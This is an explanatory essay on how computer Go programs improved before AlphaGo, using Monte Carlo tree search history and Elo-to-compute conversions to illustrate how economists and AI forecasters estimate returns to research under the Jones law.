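# Computer Go before and after AlphaGo as evidence on returns to research

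## What returns to research are and how they are measured

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Computer Go is the research area that builds programs to play it. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, Go became the next benchmark for artificial intelligence. Chess programs look ahead through moves and replies, then score the positions they reach with a formula. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Go programs of the same design, such as GNU Go, did not play well enough.

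From 2006 programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves and judges each one by the results of many simulated continuations, and their programs got stronger year after year. Between 2015 and 2017, the London company DeepMind combined this kind of search with deep neural networks trained partly on games that the program played against itself. The resulting programs, AlphaGo and its successors, were far stronger than any before them.

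Returns to research are how much a field's technology improves when its research effort doubles. Economists study them for whole industries and summarize them in one number, r. AI forecasters use r to study what happens to software when the effort spent on it rises steeply. In Go, returns to research would measure how much stronger research made the programs, and whether the same effort produced larger gains in some years than in others. Go is an awkward case for forecasters because one number would have to cover both the years of steady progress and the leap in playing strength.

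### The Jones law

Most estimates of r start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate it, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology. For software, A can stand for efficiency, the computing power that a program from some base year needs to reach a given strength divided by the computing power that a newer program needs. I is research input, the effort spent on improvement at a given time, which researchers measure in people, papers, money or tests. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A.

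The parameter θ sets the general pace and depends on the choice of units. Counting researchers in thousands instead of one by one changes θ but not β or λ.

β describes what past success does to present progress. When β is positive, the same effort yields a lower growth rate the further the technology has come. With β equal to 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve. Economists put this as "ideas get harder to find". The reason is simple enough, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out: people can find each idea only once, and they tend to use up the easy ones early. Developers of language models gained a good deal by removing duplicated text from their training data, and they cannot gain it again.

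λ describes what happens when more people work at the same moment. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The returns parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A and research input at a steady rate g_I. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant as well, which means that A^β grows exactly as fast as I^λ. The growth rate of A^β is β g_A and that of I^λ is λ g_I. Setting them equal gives

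r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

If research input grows 20% a year and efficiency grows 30% a year, both at continuous rates, r is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Each doubling of research input then multiplies efficiency by about 2.8, which is one and a half doublings. With yearly compounding, r would be 1.44, a difference much smaller than the other uncertainties in such work.

If input keeps growing at a constant rate, the law also implies that efficiency growth will approach a steady rate, equal to r times the growth rate of input. If efficiency grows faster than this, A^β outpaces I^λ and progress slows, while slower growth has the opposite effect. This adjustment can take a long time, however, and a field may not reach the steady rate within its recorded history.

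### From growth rates to an estimate

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. It needs almost no data, and it is right when both series grow steadily.

The naive estimate can also be badly wrong. If a team stays the same size for ten years in a field where β and λ are both 1, then under the Jones law its program gains the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. Efficiency grows while input does not, so the naive estimate is infinite, although the true r is 1. Real cases are milder, but Erdil and colleagues found a large error in the best data they had, on the open-source chess engine Stockfish. Its efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew 23% a year, for a naive estimate of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted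 the law itself to the full series, with a model that allowed for sudden jumps, they estimated r at 0.83. By their analysis, the naive method does well when research input rises throughout and λ is large, but the fitted λ for Stockfish was only 0.39.

Most fields have too little data to fit the law. It has three unknown parameters, so an analyst needs to know A on at least four dates, and on more if the data are noisy. Even with more dates, if efficiency and input both climb smoothly, they are so closely correlated that an analyst can estimate the ratio λ/β but learn almost nothing about λ or β alone. For productivity in the United States, the correlation between the two series is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 yearly observations give only about as much information as three for telling β and λ apart. The same data do not establish that research input mattered, since a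 λ of zero fits them nearly as well. The evidence that input mattered is stronger for Stockfish, with a p-value of 0.004.

Deciding what to count as research input is harder, and no statistical method solves it. For chess, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or all the researchers in the world who work on game-playing programs. A small new group usually grows faster than a large old one, so the narrow count tends to give a lower r. If the software's efficiency grows 30% a year, the naive r is 0.5 with an input series that grows 60% a year and 1.5 with one that grows 20%.

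Counts of a field's research effort may also miss relevant work done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, give the example of residual connections, a design element common in language models that owes much to work on computer vision. Economists call it a spillover when one field benefits from research that people did and paid for in another.

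### Why forecasters watch r = 1

As long as people do the research, input grows with budgets and hiring, and a higher r means more progress for the money, with no special change when r passes 1. That value matters once software is good enough to do all the research on software.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models research input as I = cA, where A is software efficiency and c is a fixed stock of computers, because doubling efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into the Jones law gives a growth rate of θ c^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and in the equation progress accelerates without limit. If r is below 1, progress slows down, and if r is exactly 1, it continues at a constant rate.

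Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If the requirement then keeps growing by half each time, each doubling is shorter than the last, and their total time approaches eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

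The result assumes that computing power is not a bottleneck, which many readers will doubt. Automated researchers may need to run experiments, and better software does not necessarily make those cheaper. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending at a leading AI company goes to computing. Under a standard way of combining labour and computing power, r then falls to a third of its measured value if computing power is held fixed, which lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.63. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on AI research and got conflicting results. In one, extra labour could readily replace computing power. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could hardly replace it at all.

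Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the historical estimates of r come from years in which computing power grew very fast. Some of the progress that analysts credit to researchers may have come from more computing power, in which case r would be lower if computing power stopped growing. Chan and colleagues also note that r has to fall below 1 at some point, because software cannot improve past physical limits.

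Go programs do no research, so an r above 1 for Go would not imply that they were about to improve themselves without limit. Go is useful to forecasters as an example of how software improves with human effort, including effort that leads to a new method.

### Three meanings of "constant returns"

Writers use "constant returns" for three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

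Here the phrase means that θ, β and λ keep the same values over the whole period, so one equation describes both the early and late years. A series with a sudden jump tests this assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does not make it in its theory. The paper lets the strength of each effect change over time, which allows for temporary "growth spurts".

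Some people would say "constant returns" when r equals 1, since each doubling of research then doubles efficiency. This usage refers only to the size of r, so λ and β can still change over time, as long as they change in proportion.

Economists say a process has constant returns to scale when doubling every input doubles its output. Cunningham and colleagues assume this when they combine researchers, computing for experiments and computing for automated researchers into a single measure of effort. The closest equivalent in the Jones law is λ = 1.

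A field in which λ stayed at 0.4 and β at 0.5 for thirty years would have constant returns in the sense used here, with an r of 0.8. But doubling its research staff would speed up progress by only 32%, and growth would slow every year if the staff stayed the same size.

### Published values for other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess and four other kinds of software. These are linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate resources under given constraints; computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error; and SAT solving, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

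| Software | What efficiency saves | Years | Central r | Interval | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computing power to play | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | Computing power to solve | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | Computing power to train | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Training experience | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
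| SAT solving | Computing power to solve | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |

The intervals cover 90% of the probability, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval from the published standard error. Four of the five intervals include 1.

The chess figure is based on 255 measurements of strength and daily counts of tests. Each of the others is based on a single number for output, the average speed at which efficiency doubled, and the number of people who published on the subject. Erdil and colleagues began with a very loose prior guess, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, and used the one output number to narrow it. They had too little data to check whether the Jones law fits these fields. The value for SAT solving, the highest in the table, is based on especially little evidence. A study of solvers had concluded that better algorithms contributed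 at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to estimate one for the software.

Later estimates also cluster around or somewhat above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate 1.89 for language models, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Tadepalli, who looked at the computing power needed to run AI models instead of to train them, estimates 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Cunningham and colleagues use a round 1, on the grounds that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. Estimates for the American economy as a whole are much lower, between about 0.25 and 0.32.

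Neither the table nor the list of published estimates that Tadepalli compiled in October 2026 includes Go. The closest figure is one that Forethought quotes from OpenAI, that the efficiency of training Go programs doubled every four months over a short period. This is a growth rate for A, and r can't be calculated from it without a matching growth rate for research input. Any value of r for Go is therefore an illustration, and is only as reliable as the inputs used to calculate it.

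### Elo ratings, ranks and handicap stones

Measuring progress in Go starts with playing strength, for which there are two scales.

The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, came from chess. It turns results into points such that a given difference in points always means the same expected score. In the usual version, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

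per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points means about 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. In chess, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player has about 1500 points and a national-level player more than 2000, so the stronger of the two would expect to score about 95%. Only differences matter. Adding 1,000 points to everybody would change no prediction, and for the same reason 2000 points on a Go list and 2000 on a chess list have nothing to do with each other.

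*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports, from records of games between programs and people, that Go programs have gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. At that pace, each year's best program would win about 62% of its games against the previous year's. The study rates AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, at 5135 and the leading human player, Shin Jinseo, at 3800. Taken literally, that gap means Shin would win about one game in 2,200. But the two have never played, and AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other programs, so the gap is best taken to mean only that the program is far stronger than he is.

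On the older scale, beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The amateur dan ranks come next and count up from 1 dan to about 7. Professionals have a separate series from 1 to 9 dan, and a professional 1 dan is usually much stronger than an amateur 1 dan.

Players use amateur ranks to set handicaps. In an even game, Black moves first and White receives a few points in compensation. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move, roughly one for each rank of difference and normally no more than nine. Organisers of matches between programs and professionals also gave the programs handicap stones, so much of the early record consists of results such as "won with seven stones".

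The number of Elo points equivalent to one handicap stone depends on how strong the players are. Beginners play erratically, so a difference of one rank, or about one stone, changes the odds between them only a little, but it changes the odds between strong amateurs considerably more. Estimating r for Go also requires working out how much computing power one Elo point is equivalent to, because Elo gains are additive and software efficiency gains are multiplicative.

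## Turning playing strength into software efficiency

An analyst can convert Elo gains from better software into software efficiency by estimating how much more hardware the older program would have needed to make the same gains.

More hardware makes a Go program stronger because the program can examine more continuations before it has to move. In the middle of the range of strength, each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly the same number of Elo points. That number is the compute slope, k. A program running on computing power C then has a rating of

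E = S + k log10 C

where S depends only on the software. Suppose a newer program is ΔE points stronger than an older one on the same machine. The older program can catch up if it gets extra computing power worth ΔE points, which is a factor of

10^(ΔE/k)

This factor is the gain in software efficiency. With a slope of 300, a lead of 300 points means a tenfold gain, and a lead of 600 points means a hundredfold gain.

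The formula assumes equal hardware, which programs from different years rarely had. If the newer program is 600 points stronger but also ran on 20 times the computing power, the hundredfold gain includes the faster machine. Dividing by 20 leaves a fivefold gain for the software.

### Giving one program more hardware

The most direct way to measure k is to give the same program more and more computing power and see how many more games it wins. Grace's 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, includes two such tests on Go programs. In one, published in 2011, Baudiš and Gailly increased the number of simulated games, or playouts, that the program Pachi could run before each move, and rated it by its results against another program. In the other, from 2008, Dailey tested MoGo, then one of the best programs, and the much weaker FatMan. He chose starting numbers of playouts that made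 the two about equally strong, then kept doubling both.

According to Grace, a sixfold speedup adds about 260 Elo points in the middle of the range. The base-10 logarithm of 6 is 0.778, so a tenfold speedup adds 260/0.778, or about 334 points. A doubling adds about 100 points, enough for a program to win roughly 64% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power.

In both tests the gains shrank as the programs got stronger, so 334 is too high for the top of the range. Pachi also gained less from extra playouts when Baudiš and Gailly spread them over a cluster of computers without fast shared memory. The slope therefore depends on the kind of hardware as well as the amount.

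Dailey's starting budgets also allow a comparison without Elo. MoGo with 64 playouts per move was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024, so it needed one sixteenth as many. Whether it also needed one sixteenth of the computing power depends on how long each program takes per playout. Where an old program still runs, the best way to measure efficiency is to cut the newer program's budget until it wins only half its games against the old one. Few such comparisons exist for Go, so analysts have to estimate efficiency from Elo and a slope.

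### A slope from three decades of programs

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso) estimates the slope from historical data instead. It uses records of games to work out each program's rating and the speed of its hardware, then fits a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of speed. The paper uses only data from 1990 onwards, because little is known about the hardware of earlier programs. Computing power grew by about 95% a year over this period.

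Across the 104 observations, ten times more computing power goes with a rating 246 points higher (standard error 24). Differences in computing power account for 49% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.49). Ratings typically fall 396 points from the fitted line, a gap that corresponds on that line to a 40-fold difference in computing power.

The slope of the line also includes some of the gains from better algorithms, because computing power is the regression's only variable. A programmer in 2010 had a much faster machine than one in 1995, and also fifteen more years of techniques to draw on. If software alone added 30 points a year, this could raise the slope by up to 100 points, since computing power took more than three years to grow tenfold. An inflated slope makes software progress look smaller than it was.

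This is less of a problem for Thompson, Ge and Manso, who asked what more computing power brings and included the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Some methods outperform others only on a fast computer, and Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on large numbers of playouts, is plausibly one of them. A study of returns to research, though, has to count the invention of such a method as progress in software.

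Any two series that rise over time will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other, so Thompson, Ge and Manso also compared the change in rating from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. They found a slope of 209, with a standard error of 37. In principle, the same regression also estimates how much ratings rise per step when hardware stays the same. That estimate is 1.5 points, but its standard error is 35 points, which adds up to about 3,600 points over 103 steps. The data are therefore compatible with either no software progress or a great deal of it.

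The regression's slope is lower than the one from controlled tests, although it should be higher because the regression attributes some of the gains from software to hardware. One likely reason is noise in the hardware figures, which give the processors' theoretical speed but not how long a program spent on each move or how well it used the machine. Errors of this kind pull a fitted slope towards zero. Another reason is that many of the ratings are not true Elo ratings but were converted from ranks, as discussed below.

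### What 1,000 points are worth

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 246 points, then a gain of 1,000 points on equal hardware is equivalent to a 10^(1000/246), or about 12,000-fold, gain in efficiency. If it adds 334 points, the efficiency gain is about 980-fold. Sampling error widens the range further, because the 95% interval around 246 runs from about 199 to 293, which implies a gain of between 2,600-fold and 106,000-fold.

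| Evidence | Elo per tenfold | Elo per doubling | Efficiency gain for 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, one program on more hardware (Grace) | 334 | 101 | 980 |
| Go, regression across programs (Thompson, Ge and Manso) | 246 | 74 | 12,000 |
| Go, regression on changes (same study) | 209 | 63 | 62,000 |
| Chess, Stockfish speedups (Erdil and colleagues) | 329 | 99 | 1,100 |
| Chess, regression across programs (Thompson, Ge and Manso) | 242 | 73 | 14,000 |

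The Stockfish row uses the constant from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of r in chess. They equated a lead of ΔE points with an efficiency gain of exp(ΔE/142.987), or 329 points per tenfold gain. This is close to the 334 for Go, but the match is only weak support because estimates for chess vary so much. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, used only 200 points per tenfold.

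The disagreement matters less for r than for A, because r depends on growth rates, which depend on the logarithm of A. The growth rate of efficiency is 2.3 times the points gained per year, divided by k. If a program gains 1,000 points in ten years on unchanged hardware, its efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 94% a year with the lower slope and 69% with the higher one. These rates differ by a factor of 1.36, and naive estimates of r would differ by the same factor.

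The choice of slope matters far more once the gains from hardware are subtracted. Computing power in Go grew by 0.29 powers of ten a year, which at a slope of 246 accounts for 71 of the 84 points that programs gained in an average year. The remaining 13 points are attributed to software, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 13% a year. At a slope of 334, hardware accounts for 97 points, more than the programs gained in total, so software would have been getting worse every year. The two growth rates cover different periods, since the ratings go back to the 1970s and the hardware data only to 1990. But the main problem is that the 84 points and the 334 points are on different scales.

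### From ranks to points

Many of the ratings in this history come from handicap games. In the 2021 thesis version of *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Manso numbered the ranks from 30 kyu up to professional 9 dan, then calculated a program's rank by taking its human opponent's rank and subtracting one for each handicap stone the program received. He counted four professional grades as one stone, because the whole professional range covers only about two. By this rule, a program that took seven stones against a 9 dan professional was about an amateur 1 dan. The formula doesn't include the result of the game, so as written it gives the same rank whether the program won or lost.

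Subtracting one rank per stone is also questionable for large handicaps, which were used in much of the early record. The Go server KGS uses the same rule to rate its players, but according to KGS's *Rating System Math* the relationship is probably not linear beyond a few stones.

Manso then converted the ranks into points on the European Go Federation's scale. An amateur 1 dan has 2100 points, each amateur grade is worth 100 and each professional grade 30, and a professional 9 dan has 2940. A gap of 100 European points corresponds to a larger Elo gap between stronger players. Under the European Go Database's published rules, a player 100 points weaker than the opponent wins about 38% of the time at 20 kyu but only 19% at amateur 7 dan. Those percentages correspond to gaps of 87 and 248 points in the usual Elo formula. A program that improves from amateur 1 dan to 7 dan gains 600 European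 points, or about 1,240 Elo points.

The conversion can account for much of the gap between the two slopes. At 1 kyu, 100 European points are worth about 165 Elo points, so a slope of 246 measured at that level would be about 400 in Elo. The conversion rate changes with strength, so no single factor corrects the whole series.

Estimates of how many Elo points a stone is worth, collected in Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016), range from about 50 on the server IGS, where the typical player is around 4 kyu, to a constant 270 in the American Go Association's ratings. KGS uses 148 for weaker players and 226 for strong ones. Labelle considers the American constant clearly too high for weak players, and he found that the European Go Federation's curve does not fit the Federation's own game results well. For a program that improves by four stones, the lowest and highest estimates give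 gains of 200 and 1,080 Elo points. At a slope of 334 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, these correspond to fourfold and 1,700-fold gains in efficiency.

The number of Elo points assigned to each stone can also reverse the result of the subtraction. On the European scale, 84 points a year is a little under one amateur grade, close to Grace's estimate that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. At KGS's 148 to 226 Elo points per stone, a stone a year leaves 51 to 129 points for software after subtracting the 97 from hardware. Efficiency would then have grown 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year instead of falling. This fits Grace's judgement that hardware accounted for around half of the progress. All these figures are illustrations, and they show that the number of stones gained is much more certain than the efficiency gain calculated from it.

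### Ratings from separate pools

European grades stop at professional 9 dan. For programs at that level, Manso used developers' published Elo ratings, where available. AlphaGo Zero's rating, 5185 in the thesis and 5135 in the later paper, is one of these. His series therefore changes scale just as the programs overtake the best human players.

Ratings from two groups of programs can't be compared if the groups have never played each other, even indirectly through common opponents. An arbitrary offset of 500 points between the groups would look like a 31-fold gain in efficiency at a slope of 334 points per tenfold increase in compute, and like a 108-fold gain at a slope of 246. If a series combines two such groups, a jump in it may be partly due to this offset.

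In *Revised European go ratings*, a discussion on a Go forum, the Go player gennan (2017) translated DeepMind's ratings into professional ranks, using a formula for how much Elo a rank is worth. The formula put the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 at 7 dan. It put the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 at 12 dan, three grades above the highest rank. No human results are available to check the formula at that level.

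Another problem is that games between versions of the same program can overstate the rating gap between them. Two versions usually share habits and blind spots, and the one that searches deeper can find the other's mistakes in the kinds of positions both tend to reach. It may therefore win more often than the two versions' results against unrelated opponents would predict.

Computer chess has a possible example. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper was worth about 200 points. Levy and Newborn estimated that each extra level requires a computer about six times as fast. They also found that the best programs gained 200 points for each level that faster hardware had added between 1978 and 1989. Grace objects that this would mean almost none of the gain came from eleven years of work on software, which she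 finds implausible. In a later comparison on equal hardware, version 4.1 of the program Rybka was rated about 200 points above version 1.1, so software can produce gains of that size.

Efficiency depends on the ratio ΔE/k, so an inflated gap ΔE causes less error when the slope k comes from the same kind of games. If self-play inflates both by 50%, the ratio stays the same. The error is large when ΔE comes from self-play and k comes from games against a mixed field. DeepMind ran its own hardware tests on AlphaGo, so a matching slope exists.

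### When the slope changes

Even with perfect ratings, k would not be constant. The results of Grace's two Go tests flatten at the upper end, and Belle's gain per level shrank above 2000 points. Gains must eventually shrink because a program that already plays perfectly can't improve by searching further. Researchers have studied the same limit on small board games.

When the slope varies, the efficiency gain has to be calculated separately for each range of strength and the results multiplied. Suppose a program improves by 1,000 points, and the slope is 334 points per tenfold increase in computing power over the first 500 points and half that over the rest. The first 500 points represent a 31-fold gain and the next 500 nearly a 1,000-fold gain, for a total of about 31,000-fold. A constant slope of 334 would have given 980-fold. Using a mid-range slope for very strong programs therefore understates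 how much computing power their software saves.

The old and new programs may also gain Elo at different rates as they are sped up. If the gap is 600 points, and the older program gains 200 points per tenfold speedup while the newer one gains 334, the older program would have to run 1,000 times faster to draw level. The newer one would have to slow down 62-fold to fall to the older one's level. Both factors are valid measures of the same improvement. If the older program stopped gaining before it drew level, its factor would be infinite, whatever Elo conversion was used.

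This is a general feature of software. Erdil and colleagues treat efficiency as something analysts infer with a model rather than observe directly, and they note that a new method may save far more computing power on large problems than on small ones. A single value of A averages over those differences. When programmers refine one method, that average probably varies little with the playing strength at which analysts measure it, but it can vary a lot when they replace the method.

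### Elo, its logarithm or its exponential

The Jones law works with growth rates, which need a meaningful zero, so the Elo rating itself is a poor choice for A, even though using it would avoid the compute slope. A gain of 84 points is 4.2% for a program rated 2000, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would make it 2.8% without changing the programs. Ratings have also risen by roughly constant amounts while computing power has grown exponentially. If research effort grew exponentially too, the percentage growth of the rating would shrink towards zero, and so would r.

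Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the form of A that eventually grows exponentially when effort grows exponentially. The logarithm of Elo fails this test by more than Elo does. Thompson, Ge and Manso fit the logarithm of ratings to the logarithm of computing power because economists normally write production functions that way. The R² was 0.63, compared with 0.49 for plain ratings, but the two are not directly comparable because they measure fit to different quantities. In the logarithmic fit, ten times the computing power raises a rating by about 12%, which is 240 points at 2000 and 490 at 4000. Returns to hardware would then increase with strength, but in the controlled tests they decreased.

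That leaves an exponential, and the Elo formula contains one. In the form given in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a player with a 400-point lead is ten times as likely to win as to lose. An analyst could therefore set A to 10^(E/400), the odds of beating some fixed opponent, without any data on hardware. Adding the same number of points to every rating would only multiply A by a constant, which θ absorbs.

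The odds and the computing-power efficiency are powers of each other, and r depends on which one the analyst chooses. Let B = A^m. Then B grows m times as fast as A, and substituting it into the Jones law gives

(1/B)(dB/dt) = m θ B^(−β/m) I^λ

Converting from odds to efficiency leaves the exponent λ unchanged but divides β by m, which multiplies r by m. Here m is 400/k, where k is the slope, so m is 1.2 for a slope of 334 and 1.6 for a slope of 246. An r of 0.8 measured in odds would be 0.96 in efficiency with the first slope and 1.3 with the second.

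An r of 1 therefore has no special meaning unless A is in the right unit. Grace argues that to predict whether a self-improving process would accelerate, one should probably measure progress in the same units as the inputs. For software that does its own research, this suggests measuring progress in computing power. The published estimates for chess, linear programming and SAT solving do this, so an r for Go is comparable with them only if it uses the same unit.

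## Progress within one method: Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 to 2015

Before 2006 the strongest Go programs were large collections of hand-written rules. In 1997 Hiroshi Yamashita described his program Aya as a kind of expert system, a mass of if-statements. Aya first searched up to nine moves deep to find which groups of stones the opponent could capture. It then estimated territory and compared about 1,000 positions per move, looking only two moves ahead across the whole board.

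Go programmers could not copy the methods that let chess programs look much further ahead. The first two moves in Go can be played in 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways, compared with 400 in chess, and the number of continuations keeps growing at a similar pace. Chess programs also score a position largely by adding up the values of the pieces (IEEE Spectrum, 2014). In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the group around it will survive. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) attributes the failure of chess-style search in Go to both the number of moves and the lack of a good general scoring formula.

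According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Faster machines let programs look further ahead, but this helped little because their formulas for judging positions were poor.

The best record of the hand-written programs comes from a yearly tournament that the Ing Foundation of Taiwan sponsored until 2000. The winning program played three young trainees or amateurs of about 5 or 6 dan, and the foundation paid a prize for each lower handicap at which a program won the match. Nick Wedd's list of games between people and programs, on computer-go.info, shows that Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. HandTalk won the 15-stone and 13-stone prizes in 1995 and the 11-stone prize in 1997. From 1998 to 2000 the winning programs played nine games at nine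 stones and lost them all.

Opponents who knew a program well could do far better than the Ing trainees, who played it once. In 1998 Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan, beat the program Many Faces of Go after giving it a 29-stone handicap.

### How the search works

Counting the score is easy at the end of a game of Go, so a program can judge a position without a scoring formula. It plays random moves from the position until the game is over, many times, and counts how often each side wins. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (2025) credits Bernd Brügmann's Gobble, from 1993, as the first Go program to collect such statistics. *Learning to Play* reports that researchers regarded it as a curiosity and that little followed for ten years. In 2003 Bouzy and Helmstetter tried random games again and got reasonable moves from them.

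Random games alone have a serious weakness. If a move wins against most replies and loses to one good reply, random opponents will usually miss that reply, and the move will look strong however many games the program plays. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, dealt with this by storing the positions the program had visited in a tree and using their results to steer later games. This is Monte Carlo tree search, and it repeats four steps until time runs out:

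1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position with a move it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion. It adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Simulation. It plays the game out from there with random or nearly random moves, without storing them. This is the playout.
4. Back-up. It adds the result, a win or a loss, to the counts of every position on the path it took through the tree.

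The tree grows unevenly because good moves receive more visits. Once the program has found a strong reply to a move, it sends most later games through that reply, and the move's winning rate falls. The weakness of purely random games therefore disappears as the number of visits grows.

Much depends on the selection step. If the program always chose the move with the best winning rate so far, a good move that lost its first few playouts might never get another chance. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), took a rule from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best and machines that might pay better. Their method, UCT, chooses the move j with the highest value of

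w_j/n_j + c √(ln n / n_j)

Here n is the number of simulated games that have passed through the position, n_j is the number that continued with move j, and w_j is the number of those games won by the player to move. The first term is the winning rate of move j. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves with fewer trials. The constant c sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose a position has had 100 simulated games. Move A was played in 70 of them and won 42, and move B was played in 30 and won 15. With c = √2, the value in the original slot-machine rule, A scores 0.60 + 0.36 = 0.96 and B scores 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05. The program therefore tries B in the next game, although B has a lower win rate. If B then loses four games in a row, its score drops just below A's and the search returns to A. With c = 0.5, the program would have chosen A, which would have scored 0.73 to B's 0.70. Programmers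 tune c by experiment.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of simulated games grows. They tested it on artificial games with random values, not on Go. Some games had a choice of two moves per turn and lasted twenty turns, and others had eight moves per turn and lasted eight turns. They averaged the results over 200 games of each kind, with 200 runs on each game. To find the right move every time, UCT had to examine about as many positions as alpha-beta, the standard chess search. It could be faster if a small error rate was acceptable. When random games were played without a tree, the error rate stayed substantial.

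UCT's advantage in Go was that it gave a usable answer when time ran out early and needed no scoring formula, not that it searched a complete tree with less computation. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* found that UCT does badly at chess compared with even a shallow conventional search, and that a good scoring formula does not fix this.

The random games came from statistical mechanics and the selection rule from the study of slot machines. Some of the research behind the progress in Go was therefore a spillover from other fields, and counting only Go programmers would leave it out.

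### Refining the method

Programmers adopted the method within months. Crazy Stone won the gold medal on the small 9 by 9 board at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, and MoGo, by Sylvain Gelly and others in France, became its main rival. Zen, Pachi and Many Faces of Go, each written by one or two people, and Fuego, written by a university group, soon used the same search. Much of the difference between these programs came from how well they filled in the parts of the search that UCT does not specify.

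UCT allows a playout to finish the game in any way, but purely random moves produce games unlike those people play. *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015) reports that MoGo's developers soon found their program played better if its playouts favoured moves that fit common local patterns, such as a reply next to the last stone. In 2007 Coulom went further and used records of human games to estimate how likely a good player is to choose a move, given the pattern around it and other features.

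These estimates, or move priors, also help in the search tree. With progressive widening, a program considers only the most likely moves at first and adds others as visits increase. With progressive bias, it adds a term based on the estimate to the UCT score, and that term shrinks as visits increase. Both methods spare the program from trying hundreds of moves once each before it can tell them apart. Programmers were still improving move priors in October 2015, when the programmer of Ray, a newer program, said it had become stronger after he changed how it learned move preferences, according to computer-go.info's *2015 CGF Open*.

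Gelly and David Silver's rapid action value estimation (RAVE), from 2007, gets more information out of each playout. In Go a useful point is often useful whether a player takes it now or ten moves later, so RAVE credits a move with the result of every playout in which the player made it at any later time. One playout updates the counts for dozens of moves instead of one. Brügmann had already credited moves this way in Gobble.

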